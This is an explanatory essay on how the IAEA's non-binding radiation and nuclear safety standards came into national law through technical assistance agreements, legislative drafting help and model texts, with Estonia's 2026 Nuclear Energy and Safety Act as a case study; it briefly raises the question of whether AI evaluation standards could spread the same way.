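# How voluntary IAEA safety standards entered national law through technical assistance, and whether AI evaluation standards could spread the same way

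## What the IAEA safety standards are and why they are voluntary

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. It also publishes safety standards for protecting people and the environment from radiation, covering power reactors, medical and industrial radiation sources, transport, waste and emergencies. No state has to follow these standards in its own activities. In a brief on nuclear safety law, the IAEA (2022) explained that it must apply them to its own operations and that states "can apply" them through national regulations. Many countries' nuclear and radiation laws nevertheless follow them.

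Governments now want shared methods for AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They may have to spread those methods without a treaty. They can study more than sixty years of nuclear safety standards to see how norms that nobody has to adopt end up in national law.

### What the Statute authorises

The IAEA's power to write safety standards comes from its founding treaty, the Statute, which 70 states signed on 26 October 1956. Article III.A.6 authorises the Agency to "establish or adopt" standards of safety for the protection of health, life and property, in consultation with the United Nations and its specialised agencies. The Agency may apply the standards to its own operations. It may also apply them to operations that use materials, services, equipment, facilities or information it has supplied or arranged,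 which is the basis for the duty attached to assisted projects. Elsewhere, it may apply them only at the request of the parties to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement, or of a state that wants them applied to any of its own nuclear activities.

Under the Statute, a member state that takes no assistance from the IAEA and does not ask it to apply the standards has no obligation to follow them. Article III.D supports this reading by requiring the Agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". Tonhauser, who then headed the nuclear law section of the Agency's legal office, wrote in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009) that the standards do not bind member states, which may adopt them at their own discretion in legislation or regulations.

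The Agency used the power early. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (1996), the Board of Governors, the member-state representatives who direct the Agency's work, approved a first set of radiation protection measures in March 1960. Transport regulations followed in 1961 and the first Basic Safety Standards, the general requirements for radiation protection, in 1962. A programme for power reactors began in 1974 and produced five codes and 55 guides in about ten years. For the science, the Agency relied on outside bodies, especially the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose recommendations it promised in 1960 to follow as far as possible. The Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Labour Organization, the World Health Organization and two other bodies co-sponsored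 the Basic Safety Standards that the Board approved in 1994.

### Three levels, "shall" and "should"

The standards now have three levels. The highest, the Safety Fundamentals, consists of one short text from 2006, *Fundamental Safety Principles*, which sets out the objective and principles of protection without technical detail. It was still the only entry at that level in *IAEO Safety Standards Series* (2025), a list of valid standards kept by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS. Safety Requirements turn the principles into conditions that an operator, a government or a regulatory body (the national authority that licenses, inspects and enforces) has to meet. Safety Guides recommend ways to meet them.

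Requirements use "shall" and guides use "should". In a hypothetical example, a requirement might be that a hospital shall keep an inventory of its radioactive sources, and the matching guide might recommend that the hospital should check the inventory every month. The hospital could use another method that meets the requirement. In *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, describes a guide as a consensus that the recommended measures, or equivalent ones, are necessary.

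The word "shall" in the standards can mislead new readers, because the requirements bind the Agency's own laboratories and projects but not a state's own activities. According to the IAEA's 1996 report, the drafters wrote the requirements in the style of regulatory documents so that states could choose to adopt them into their own regulations. This did much to make the standards easy to adopt, since a ministry that wanted a rule could find one already written as a regulation.

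ONR puts the number of IAEA safety standards at more than 200. The IAEA's online catalogue listed 266 publications in the series in September 2025, though that total may include editions that newer ones have replaced. The 1996 report also gave a total of over 200, at a time when the series had a fourth category, Safety Practices, that contained worked examples. Much of the current work on the series goes into guides, and the IAEA published eight Specific Safety Guides in 2024.

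### How a draft becomes a standard

Five committees do most of the review, one each for nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport, waste, and emergency preparedness. The Commission on Safety Standards oversees them and is responsible for the coherence of the whole series.

A standard starts as a short proposal, the document preparation profile, which the committees must approve before drafting begins. The IAEA (2020) then follows a numbered procedure with two rounds of review. The committees read the draft at step 7, and member states comment on it at step 8. The Agency's staff answer the comments at step 9 and check the text again at step 10. The committees review it a second time at step 11, and the Commission endorses it at step 12. The Board of Governors then approves Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General issues Safety Guides without a Board vote. Tonhauser notes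 that the committees adopt texts by consensus.

A guide on leadership and safety culture, numbered DS513 in draft, illustrates what this involves. In the first committee review, one reviewer complained that quotations from a parent standard were hard to read (IAEA, *Form for Comments*, 2024). The drafters kept them, citing the Agency's convention on quoting. In the second review, a year later, a reviewer complained that an appendix contained no recommendations and so might belong in an annex, which has a lower status (IAEA, 2025). The drafters moved the appendix's introductory paragraph and changed "may" to "should". By March 2026, the IAEA's list of drafts showed the guide at step 14, publication. Getting there had taken nearly two years from the first committee review, in addition to the time spent on drafting before it.

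Some regulators find this process slow. Rostechnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, reported that the Commission had discussed replacing the two review stages with one and cutting the time for member states' comments from 120 days to 60. A faster process also has a drawback. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) asks for stability in the series because member states may have built parts of the Fundamentals and Requirements into their own regulations.

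The membership of these committees affects what happens to the standards afterwards. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* for 2024 to 2026, every member state may nominate one senior representative to each of the five committees, or a corresponding member who comments in writing, and a Deputy Director General appoints them. At first the Agency chose a limited number of members for their technical competence. It later opened the committees, Tonhauser writes, "to promote broader adherence to the safety standards". By 2009 the transport committee had more than 120 members and the others had about 35 each.

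The Commission is smaller, with 28 members at the time Tonhauser wrote. The IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards* describes the members as senior government officials who hold national responsibility for standards and other regulatory documents. The 2020 to 2023 members listed in the IAEA's *CSS Membership* included officials from the United States, Russia, Japan, Pakistan, Morocco and South Africa. Members write or approve rules at home and judge the international text in Vienna, so some of the similarity between national and international rules probably begins here, before any assistance starts.

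Participation is open, but it has practical limits. States normally pay for their own delegates, and the committees work only in English, usually meeting twice a year for up to five days. A regulatory body with only a few staff can submit written comments but is unlikely to shape many drafts. Tonhauser adds that lawyers take no part in the process. This may help engineers from very different legal systems agree, and it leaves each country to fit the standards into its own law.

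### Where a standard can enter national law

Countries regulate radiation through layers of rules, and a standard can enter at any layer. These layers have much the same roles in each country, though their names vary.

| Layer | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The legislature | Everyone in the country | Nobody may use a radioactive source without a licence |
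| Regulation | A minister or the regulatory body, under a power in the act | Everyone who carries on the regulated activity | Each licence holder shall keep an inventory of its sources |
| Licence condition | The regulatory body, for one licence holder | That licence holder | This hospital shall check its inventory every month |
| Regulator's guide | The regulatory body | Nobody directly | A model inventory form that inspectors will accept |

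Requirements about the duties of government, such as having an independent regulatory body, suit an act. Most other "shall" statements suit regulations, which a ministry can amend without going back to parliament. Safety Guides fit most naturally into a regulator's own guides. But a "should" that a regulator copies into a licence condition becomes a legal duty for the licence holder, as the monthly check does in the example.

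A state can also choose how it uses a standard at each layer. It can copy the text into national law, in full or with changes, and the wording then stays the same until the state amends it, even if the Agency revises the original. It can instead require operators to comply with the standard by name. If the clause names a particular edition, the effect is close to copying. If it is a moving reference, which applies the standard as revised from time to time, operators' obligations change whenever the Agency issues a new version, without a vote in the national parliament. Some governments will find that convenient, and others will think it a surrender of control.

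A state can also write its own rules and check them against the standards. The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its Safety Assessment Principles, which its inspectors use to judge an operator's safety case, and it is doing the same in a continuing review of its Technical Assessment Guides. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also used the standards to derive its reference levels, which are another benchmark for national rules. ONR contributes to the standards as well, by coordinating British comments on the Agency's drafts and passing them on through committee members.

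Benchmarking leaves little trace in the text, so someone who compared British documents with the standards line by line could wrongly conclude that the standards had little influence in Britain. Copied wording is easy to see, but it doesn't show whether inspectors act on it.

### Why states kept the standards voluntary

*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), the best contemporary account of the Statute's drafting, describes a compromise. Bechhoefer and Stein had advised the United States' delegation. The Agency was to distribute nuclear material and know-how, and the negotiators feared that without controls many states would soon be able to build weapons. They gave the Agency strong powers, including access for its inspectors "at all times to all places and data" necessary for the checks, and put health and safety measures in the same article as the controls against military use.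 In return, the controls applied only through agreements with states that received help, so joining the Agency was not enough to bring a state under them.

The argument about controls took up about half of the conference's debates, and delegates were plainly concerned about sovereignty. The Soviet Union accepted the controls, but with what Bechhoefer and Stein call vague warnings about infringement of sovereignty. India objected that the Agency would gain a perpetual power over the economic life of states. Switzerland obtained an amendment, by 77 votes to none, to make clear that inspectors would have access only to people who worked with items the Agency had supplied.

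This quarrel was mostly about plutonium and uranium, with very little about dose limits or shielding. In 1956 states refused any general control that came with membership, and health and safety fell under the same rule. The evidence does not show that they refused binding health standards in particular. The larger powers' interests also fit this reading. Bechhoefer and Stein expected the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Soviet Union not to ask for assistance in the foreseeable future, so the states with the most advanced programmes had agreed to controls that would mostly fall on others. Bechhoefer and Stein still expected the health and safety standards to have "direct influence on national standards" if the Agency became active, and perhaps to make national standards uniform across the world.

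Later there were practical reasons to keep the standards voluntary. The Agency fully revised its transport regulations in 1964, 1967, 1973, 1985 and 1995, a pace that would have been hard to keep up if every change had needed the consent of treaty parties. Technical experts can also agree more easily on a text that does not bind governments.

Tonhauser goes further and argues that non-binding instruments have sometimes done better than treaties. By 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to the Agency's 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources, while only ten had agreed to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the same period. This comparison overstates the code's advantage. The convention had been open since 1994, so the count of ten leaves out every state that joined before 2003. It also concerns nuclear power plants, which most countries do not have, whereas hospitals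 and factories almost everywhere use radioactive sources. And a letter of political commitment is much easier for a government to give than ratification. The figures are fair evidence that states will sign up quickly to something voluntary, but they don't show what the 94 states did after committing.

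## The assistance agreement that makes the standards binding on assisted projects

A government takes on a duty to follow the IAEA's safety standards when it signs an agreement to receive the Agency's help. The Agency's technical cooperation programme supplies this help to member states as equipment, training and experts. The standard contract is the Revised Supplementary Agreement, or assistance agreement, which 146 states had signed by 28 November 2024. Article II, its clause on safety standards, is a single sentence, and much of its meaning comes from an older set of rules it refers to.

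### The procedure of 1960

The Board of Governors approved the first rules for assisted projects on 31 March 1960. Under *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), a state that wanted help sent the IAEA a brief description of the planned operation and, where appropriate, a statement of the safety standards it proposed to use. The Agency then decided whether standards had to apply. They applied to any assisted operation "which may lead to a radiation hazard", with these exceptions:

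- The operation involved only tiny amounts of radioactive material, or its radiation would give a person no more than 10 millirem in a week (0.1 millisievert in modern units).
- The Board judged that the Agency's help did not contribute substantially to building or running a device that produces radiation.
- The operation used radioactive material that an assisted facility had made but that had since left the facility. A hospital that bought iodine from an assisted research reactor, for example, would fall outside the rules unless the state had agreed otherwise.

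A state could propose its national standards instead of using the Agency's text. The Agency would accept them if they were consistent with its own and equally effective, or would specify the changes it wanted. Otherwise the state promised to comply with the Basic Safety Standards and the Agency's specialised regulations, and to "endeavour" to provide the conditions that the codes of practice recommended. This promise already made the distinction later expressed by "shall" and "should".

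In 1960 there was little to comply with, because the first Basic Safety Standards only appeared in 1962. Until then the Agency planned to judge a state's proposals against the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection and texts such as the International Labour Office's model safety code for industry. Many countries starting to use radioisotopes with the Agency's help had no national rules for handling them, according to the IAEA's 1961 article *Development of International Standards and Codes*. This was one reason the Agency gave priority to a manual on the subject, which it published in December 1958 as its first technical publication. It wrote the manual for small users with no other source of information. In some of these countries, the manual may have been the only written safety rules a laboratory had.

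Once an operation was under way, the state had to report each year on any doses above the limits and on its radioactive waste. It had 48 hours to tell the IAEA about a major incident, such as one that gave someone more than 12 rem (120 millisieverts). For operations with larger amounts of material, the IAEA could ask for design details and the state's plans for supervision, require extra safety measures and inspect up to twice a year. It could inspect smaller operations only after a major incident or on the Board's instructions. The state carried all the responsibility, and the IAEA accepted no liability.

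These terms were intrusive, at least on paper, but they did not oblige a state to have a regulatory body. A state had to send the Agency copies of its own inspection reports only if it carried out inspections.

### From single projects to a standing agreement

The IAEA issued a revision of these rules on 1 April 1976 under a new title, *Safety Standards and Measures*. The assistance agreement still refers to this version. On 21 February 1979, the Board approved new rules for the whole assistance programme, which updated the IAEA's *Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1960).

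The IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) covers safety in one line, which applies the Agency's standards, "where relevant", to operations that use its assistance. Before any assistance starts, the government must sign an agreement containing the conditions that the Statute requires. The principles cover all assistance, whoever funds it, so a donor country that funds a cancer centre through the Agency cannot exempt the centre from the standards.

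The 1979 rules also forbid the Agency to attach political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. The safety condition is allowed because the Statute provides for it. The Agency would probably find it harder to justify refusing all help to a country until its parliament had passed a nuclear act, since the Statute doesn't make help depend on national legislation.

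The assistance agreement put these conditions into a contract that a government signs once and that covers its later projects. The United Kingdom signed one for Hong Kong on 4 February 1983, according to the IAEA's *Information Circulars*, and Article II of that agreement uses the wording of the IAEA's model agreement. When Hong Kong passed to China on 1 July 1997, the British agreement ended and China's own agreement replaced it that day.

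The IAEA's status list, *Revised Supplementary Agreements Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance* (2024), shows how the agreement spread. Greece has the earliest date, July 1979, and Grenada the latest, November 2024. Twenty-four states signed in 1989. Most states that have signed since 2014 are in Africa, the Caribbean or the Pacific.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Russia are not on the list, much as Bechhoefer and Stein had expected. France, Germany, Japan and India are missing too. Some countries with large nuclear programmes have signed, including China, South Korea and Ukraine, but most signatories have no nuclear power plants and use radiation mainly in medicine, industry and research.

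The count of 146 also overstates how much activity the standards bind, because signing creates no duty until a state runs an operation that uses the Agency's help. Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have all signed, but Article II does not bind them in years when they run no such operation.

### What Article II covers

Article II of the IAEA's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance* requires the government to apply the 1976 rules and the relevant safety standards to "operations making use of the technical assistance". The standards apply "as they may be revised from time to time".

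The agreement applies the standards only to assisted operations. If the Agency supplies a radiotherapy unit to a public hospital, the standards bind the government for that unit, but not for X-ray machines the hospital bought itself or for a private clinic across the street. The scope is harder to determine for training. A physicist who returns from an Agency fellowship to run an assisted unit is clearly part of an assisted operation, but the agreement doesn't make clear whether the standards still apply if she moves to the private clinic. The 1960 rules counted information as a form of assistance, which supports a wide reading, but they also excluded help that contributed little to a radiation device, which supports a narrow one.

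The clause applies the standards as they are revised, which saves the Agency a great deal of negotiation. Greece accepted it in 1979, so any operation there that uses the Agency's help today would come under the Basic Safety Standards of 2014. In 1960 the Agency had promised to consult a state before changing the standards for an operation, unless the state had waived consultation in its agreement. Article II does not provide for consultation, and the government accepts future revisions when it signs.

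Article II also uses strong wording in requiring that the government "shall apply" the safety standards. Article IV, which covers physical protection (the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage), only requires a government to take the necessary measures and be "guided by" the Agency's recommendations. Article II probably does not turn every recommendation in a Safety Guide into a duty, since a government can apply a recommendation without treating it as mandatory, much as the 1960 rules asked it to "endeavour" to follow the codes of practice. The agreement does not settle this question.

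The clause does not cover most of a country's activities involving radiation. For those, the standards remain "recommendatory", as ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames put it in *International law and nuclear energy* (1995). The Board made this distinction as early as September 1960, in a decision that authorised the Director General to apply the new transport regulations to the Agency's own and assisted operations and recommended that member states use them as a basis for national legislation.

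Article II also does not mention national law or explicitly require a government to pass an act, issue regulations or set up a regulatory body. On a literal reading, a health minister could comply by ordering one hospital to follow the standards for one machine.

### Disputes and remedies

If the government and the Agency cannot settle a dispute about the agreement by negotiation, either can request arbitration under Article VI. Each appoints one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators choose a third as chairman. If one side has not appointed an arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators have not chosen a chairman within 15, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the United Nations to make the appointment. The tribunal decides by majority, and its award is final.

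Only the government and the Agency can use this procedure. A technician who receives too high a dose, or a neighbouring country worried about a research reactor, has no rights under it. The agreement doesn't set a penalty for breaking Article II, but under the Statute, if a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can curtail or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

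These remedies suit a diversion of uranium better than poor record-keeping in a hospital. Taking back a cancer treatment machine because the hospital's dose records are incomplete would harm patients, so the Agency would surely hesitate. The Agency has much more influence before it delivers anything.

### Checks before delivery

The Statute requires the Board to consider whether a project's proposed health and safety standards are adequate before approving it. The 1960 rules described examining plans in advance as necessary for judging safety measures. Under the 1979 timetable, governments had to submit detailed requests by the end of one year, and the Board approved the programme in the second February after that, so the staff had more than a year to review the requests.

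The 1979 rules give a detailed procedure for only one kind of review, in an annex on how the staff should screen requests for the risk of military use. Safeguards, the Agency's checks against such use, apply where a project makes a "substantial contribution" in one of the sensitive areas: uranium enrichment, reprocessing of spent fuel, heavy water and the handling of plutonium. The staff screen every request for equipment or experts, and the Board decides any disagreement with a state. The rules have no matching annex for safety, although the safety principle covers a much wider range of projects.

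Agency staff now carry out a radiation safety clearance before they deliver equipment that involves radiation, and they consult a database on the state of radiation safety in each country. The most important condition concerns radioactive sources. Unlike a linear accelerator, which makes its beam electrically and can be switched off, a cobalt source emits radiation constantly and can injure people for decades if its owner abandons it. The Agency therefore has good reason to ask, before a source arrives, who will license and inspect it.

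Under the voluntary 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources, a state that exports a high-activity source should also satisfy itself, as far as practicable, that the importing state has authorised the buyer and can regulate the source. A manufacturer needs an export licence from a government that may follow the code. A country without a regulatory body could then fail two checks on the same shipment, one by the Agency and one by the exporter's government.

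These checks work because a health ministry that wants a treatment unit will do some paperwork to get it. The need for treatment also limits how strict the checks can be. The Agency exists to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and every refusal leaves patients without treatment, so its staff will often be under pressure to accept arrangements that are adequate for the project but weak for the country as a whole.

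### A hospital that receives a radiotherapy unit

Suppose a country with no radiation law asks the IAEA for a cobalt-60 unit for its main public hospital. Once the government signs the assistance agreement, it must apply the standards to the unit. A typical unit contains thousands of curies of cobalt, far above the quantity at which the 1960 rules allowed the Agency to ask for design details and carry out regular inspections.

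Under Article V of the current IAEA model agreement, the government owns the equipment from the moment it leaves customs and assumes "full and exclusive responsibility" for its use, maintenance, storage and disposal. Ireland's *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance* (1990) had easier terms, under which ownership normally passed only when the Agency gave notice that its part in the project was complete. In the invented country, a government with no rules on radiation owns a dangerous source while it is still being transported from customs.

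The hospital can do a good deal on its own, but the standards soon call for things that only the state can supply:

| Need | What the hospital can do | What the state has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Prepare an application and a safety assessment | A body with legal power to grant or refuse a licence |
| Control of staff doses | Give each worker a badge that records dose | Dose limits with legal force, and a laboratory able to read the badges |
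| Inspection | Open its records and treatment room | Inspectors who do not answer to the hospital's management |
| Transport from the port | Agree a delivery date and route | Rules for carriers, customs officers and the police |
| Removal of the old source | Sign a return contract with the supplier | A rule on who pays, and a safe store if the return falls through |

The government's liabilities in the last row continue after the Agency's project closes. Cobalt-60 loses half its strength in a little over five years, so the hospital will need replacement sources for as long as it uses the unit. Each replacement has to be imported and transported by road, and the old source has to be disposed of, possibly after the project has closed.

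The assistance agreement binds the government but not the hospital, which is not a party to it. A health ministry can order a hospital it owns to keep dose records or shut down a faulty machine, but it needs a contract or a law to make a hospital owned by a university, a church or a company do the same. Ministry ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because the ministry would be judging the safety of a hospital it runs.

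The Basic Safety Standards of 2014 place requirements on governments as well as on users of radiation. Governments must establish a legal and regulatory framework and an independent regulatory body, which they can hardly do for a single machine. Once a government has written an act, appointed inspectors and set dose limits for the cobalt unit, it would have to deliberately exclude the X-ray department next door. A law that covers every user takes little more work to draft than a law for one hospital, and it also prepares the country for its next request for assistance.

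A government can get the machine in easier ways than passing a national law. It can issue a ministerial order for the one hospital, borrow a foreign physicist to inspect it, and rely on the Agency's review of the design. The 1960 rules left room for this because they covered the safety of the operation and not the rest of the country. The clause therefore gives a government a practical reason to pass a national law, but it can still avoid one.

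In 2018, 58 years after the Board first made the standards a condition of help, the IAEA acknowledged that evaluations over many years had found many states without adequate infrastructure for radiation safety. It did so in *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, a Safety Guide on how to build a national system. By the 1990s the Agency was using technical cooperation to help states build the systems they needed to adopt the Basic Safety Standards (IAEA, 1999). It would have had less reason to do this if the clause in the assistance agreement had been enough.

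### In what sense there was no treaty

No multilateral treaty contains the safety standards as a whole, although some transport treaties include rules drawn from them. The IAEA's 1996 report listed the nuclear conventions as legally binding and the standards as non-binding. Governments never held a diplomatic conference to agree on the dose limit for hospital technicians, and no parliament had to ratify one.

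The method still depends on binding law, because the Statute is a treaty and each assistance agreement binds one government and the Agency. Ireland published its agreement as No. 12 in the Irish Treaty Series for 1990. The agreement needed no ratification and entered into force when the second party signed, so it required much less formality than a convention.

"Without a treaty" means that states accepted the standards one at a time, for limited purposes, and in exchange for assistance they wanted. They did not have to agree with each other on the content, and the Agency could revise it without asking them to sign again. The Agency could offer these agreements because the states that signed the Statute had already created an organisation with the legal authority to sign them and a programme of assistance to provide.

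## Help with drafting national nuclear laws

A government that accepts a cobalt unit may find that it needs a national law, and many health ministries have nobody who has written one. The IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs helps countries draft or revise nuclear law, a service called legislative assistance. According to the IAEA's *Legislative assistance*, any member state can ask for this help, however small its nuclear activities. It covers safety, security, safeguards and liability (who pays after an accident).

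Unlike the assistance agreement, legislative assistance creates no duty to follow the standards, but it can shape a law that applies to the whole country.

### From a request to a draft act

The IAEA reorganised this work in 1997. Carlton Stoiber, a former deputy general counsel of the United States nuclear regulator, described the process in *Building a Stronger Framework of Nuclear Law*, a 2003 article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. A state requests help, and the IAEA expects it to accept periodic reviews of its legislative work afterwards. The state's own experts then write a first draft and send it in a working language, normally English, so many ministries must translate a long technical text before the IAEA can comment on it.

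The Office of Legal Affairs gives the draft to a recognised expert in nuclear law for a desk review. The expert first checks it for gaps, contradictions and confused responsibilities, then compares it with accepted international practice, mainly as the IAEA's standards describe it, and with the treaties that the state has joined or might join. The state receives detailed comments and recommendations.

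The safety standards enter the process at the comparison with international practice. Stoiber presents them as guidelines that help states harmonise their laws, but an expert who reviews a draft against them will tend to comment on any departure. The drafters can keep the departure if they defend it, but a small team may find it easier to adopt the standard.

IAEA staff and the state's drafters can then meet for several days, usually in Vienna, to go through the comments. The IAEA wants both lawyers and technical experts to attend, because lawyers alone may borrow rules from other fields that do not suit radiation, and scientists alone may write an act that the country's courts and ministries cannot apply. The state revises its draft and can ask for another review. Agency staff may also travel to the capital to meet officials and legislators. The IAEA comments and recommends, but leaves the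 wording mainly to the state.

The IAEA now regularly meets with members of parliament. In *Implementation of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a presentation to a national parliamentary session in February 2024, the IAEA legal officer Herbach (2024) set out the elements of a national nuclear law and referred his audience to the Agency's model provisions. Without such meetings, legislators who have never dealt with nuclear liability, for example, might remove a rule because it looks odd beside the country's ordinary law of damages.

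### Estonia's Nuclear Energy and Safety Act

Estonia recently went through the whole process. Its Radiation Act covered its existing activities, but no law dealt with nuclear power plants. In October 2023 an IAEA mission reviewed the country's preparations for nuclear power on 19 subjects, including the legal framework. In June 2024 the parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a resolution supporting nuclear energy.

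Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA did a desk review of Estonia's draft nuclear act in 2024. An IAEA team then visited from 13 to 17 January 2025, according to China Daily's *IAEA assists Estonia in drawing up nuclear law*. The team discussed the IAEA's comments with the legislative working group and explained the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a liability treaty with an international fund. Estonia belongs to an older liability convention but not to this one, so the advice went beyond the country's existing commitments.

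The team also met parliamentarians. Mario Kadastik, who chairs the parliament's Nuclear Energy Support Group, told Nuclear Engineering International that he found the comparison between nuclear law and general principles of law "very illuminating" and was glad to hear it before the bill arrived.

At the time, the Ministry of Climate planned to submit the bill to the government in June 2026, but it finished well ahead of that date. It circulated the draft for comment on 9 December 2025 (Estonian Ministry of Climate, *Ministry of Climate has sent the draft Nuclear Energy and Safety Act*, 2025). Stakeholders sent nearly 400 proposals, and the ministry took about 80 percent of them into account (ERR News, *Estonian government greenlights nuclear energy bill*). By 24 March 2026 the bill had reached the parliament's Economic Affairs Committee, which forwarded it to a first reading (Riigikogu, *Nuclear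 Energy and Safety Bill was approved by Economic Affairs Committee*, 2026).

The debate that followed was mostly about whether Estonia should have nuclear power at all. The Social Democrat Riina Sikkut accused the government of acting as a "free lawyer" for Fermi Energia, which wants to build two small reactors (ERR News' *High stakes as Estonian Parliament opens debate on nuclear energy future*). Another opposition party called for a referendum. The Social Democrats also objected that the bill gave parliament no say in approving a plant, and proposed an amendment based on the Finnish model (ERR News' *SDE wants Riigikogu to have final say on nuclear power plant*).

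The Riigikogu passed the act on 17 June 2026 (Riigikogu, 2026) by 63 votes to 10 with one abstention, according to BalticWind.EU's *Estonia's parliament passes Nuclear Energy and Safety Act*. Parliament had added a requirement that it, too, approve the construction of a nuclear power plant. The act divides licensing into phases, from preliminary assessment to decommissioning, and requires the operator to pay into a fund for dismantling the plant and disposing of its waste.

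Estonia's nuclear regulator starts work on 1 January 2027, and until then the country has no body to enforce its nuclear act. The government has allocated €2.2 million to the regulator and plans to hire 13 specialists at first and reach about 40 staff over four years, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia allocates 2.2 million euros to build nuclear regulator* (2026).

It is hard to say how much of the act came from the IAEA's advice. ERR's *Tuumaenergia ja -ohutuse seaduse eelnõu liigub edasi riigikogusse* describes the bill as bringing requirements from both the European Union and the IAEA's safety standards into national law. As an EU member, Estonia must follow European nuclear safety law anyway, so the act would probably contain many of the same rules even if the IAEA had never reviewed it. The IAEA commented at least eleven months before the consultation, early enough to affect the basic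 design, but the 400 domestic proposals later changed the text.

### The two Handbooks

Drafters can also work from two books. The *Handbook on Nuclear Law* (2003) explains what a nuclear law must cover and gives a checklist of issues. Stoiber wrote it with Alec Baer, a former chairman of the IAEA's Board, Norbert Pelzer, a German specialist in nuclear liability, and Tonhauser, who coordinated the Agency's legislative assistance at the time. Its five parts cover the regulatory body and its powers, radiation protection, the safety of particular activities such as transport and waste management, liability, and safeguards, export controls and physical protection.

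The Agency had first tried to write a model law that states could adapt. It gave up because countries' legal systems, economies and politics differed too much. In 2003 Stoiber warned that a model text, however well considered, could create more difficulties than it solved if it did not fit the country. For the same reason, he thought copying another state's act was unlikely to work.

Representatives of the states that received help nevertheless told the IAEA over the next six years that model texts of the main provisions would be valuable. Demand was also growing, since more than sixty member states without nuclear power had recently expressed interest in it, and many of them had laws that covered only medical, agricultural and industrial uses. The Agency released the new volume during its General Conference in September 2010, and IAEA's *New Tool to Draft National Nuclear Laws* describes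 it as the first consolidated set of model texts for all aspects of nuclear law.

*Handbook on Nuclear Law: Implementing Legislation* (Stoiber, Cherf and colleagues, 2010) has 15 chapters, which run from the title and definitions of an act to the repeal of older laws. Each chapter has a short explanation followed by model articles, with brackets where the state inserts its own name, ministries and choices. A country can combine the chapters into one comprehensive act, which Stoiber and colleagues prefer, or use one of them for a separate law on a subject such as waste. The model articles leave most technical detail to regulations.

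The foreword calls the texts "only a starting point and basic outline". Stoiber and colleagues reject a "one size fits all" approach and expect each state to adjust the language. They also want the greatest possible consistency between countries, because radioactive materials and accidents cross borders. These aims conflict, and Stoiber and colleagues describe the book as an attempt to balance them.

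Definitions show how difficult this balance can be. The authors recommend the IAEA's glossaries as a source but advise against copying a definition verbatim from a single treaty. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and the Vienna liability convention, for example, define "nuclear installation" differently. In safeguards and liability, however, the national wording may have to match the treaty exactly, because the IAEA or another state will apply it. The model act therefore defines "nuclear material" twice, once for general purposes and once for safeguards.

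A drafter who only fills in the brackets could also make a mistake. Stoiber and colleagues list separate control over staff among the ways to keep a regulator independent, yet their model article on resources places the regulator's employees "under the management control of" a governmental body that the drafter must name. If a ministry entered its own name, it would control the people who inspect its hospitals.

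### One provision from standard to statute

The regulator's independence is a good provision to trace because each stage has to cover it. An inspector whose salary depends on the ministry building a reactor will find it hard to stop the work. In the Safety Fundamentals, the IAEA calls for governments to establish and sustain a legal framework "including an independent regulatory body". The Safety Requirements are more specific. The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010), known as GSR Part 1 and since revised, requires a government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from bodies whose duties or interests could unduly influence it.

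The IAEA printed the second Handbook in August 2010, while it was still revising the 2000 standard that GSR Part 1 replaced, so the model text does not derive from the final version of GSR Part 1. Both texts use the phrase "effectively independent", probably because lawyers and safety experts were working on the same idea at the same time.

Stoiber and colleagues consider a regulator independent if it can set standards, license, inspect and enforce without improper pressure, since no regulator can be completely cut off from the rest of government. The law can help by separating the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy, giving its officials fixed terms and limiting the grounds for their removal. It can also give the regulator its own budget and staff, let it speak to the press, and have it report to someone who has no conflicting responsibilities.

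The model article turns the general duty into specific arrangements. It sets up a named regulator "as an effectively independent authority", supervised by, for example, the president, the prime minister or a minister with no role in promoting nuclear energy. The president or prime minister appoints the regulator's head for a fixed term, with parliament's approval, and can dismiss them only for malfeasance, abuse of office or a crime.

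Estonia's arrangements differ from the model text in several ways:

| Point | Model text of 2010 | Estonia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the regulator | "Effectively independent authority" | "Independent nuclear regulator", in ERR News' account of the bill |
| Place in government | An authority that the act itself establishes | A new function of the existing Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority |
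| Money | Adequate funds from the national budget, with a budget that the regulator prepares | €2.2 million from the government to that authority for the first stage |
| Permission to build a plant | A licence from the regulator | Approval by the regulator, the government and parliament |

Estonia has kept the idea of independence but has not created a separate body. The Handbook allows this, because it offers no model structure for a regulator and treats several as workable. For a country with no reactor, adding 13 specialists to an existing agency costs much less than creating a new one. The risk is that nuclear safety becomes a small part of an agency with many other tasks, and that its experts have to compete with colleagues for money and attention.

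Requiring parliament's approval as well is a bigger departure from the model text, but it probably does little harm to the regulator's independence. All three bodies have to agree, so parliament can block a plant that the regulator considers safe but cannot approve one that the regulator has rejected.

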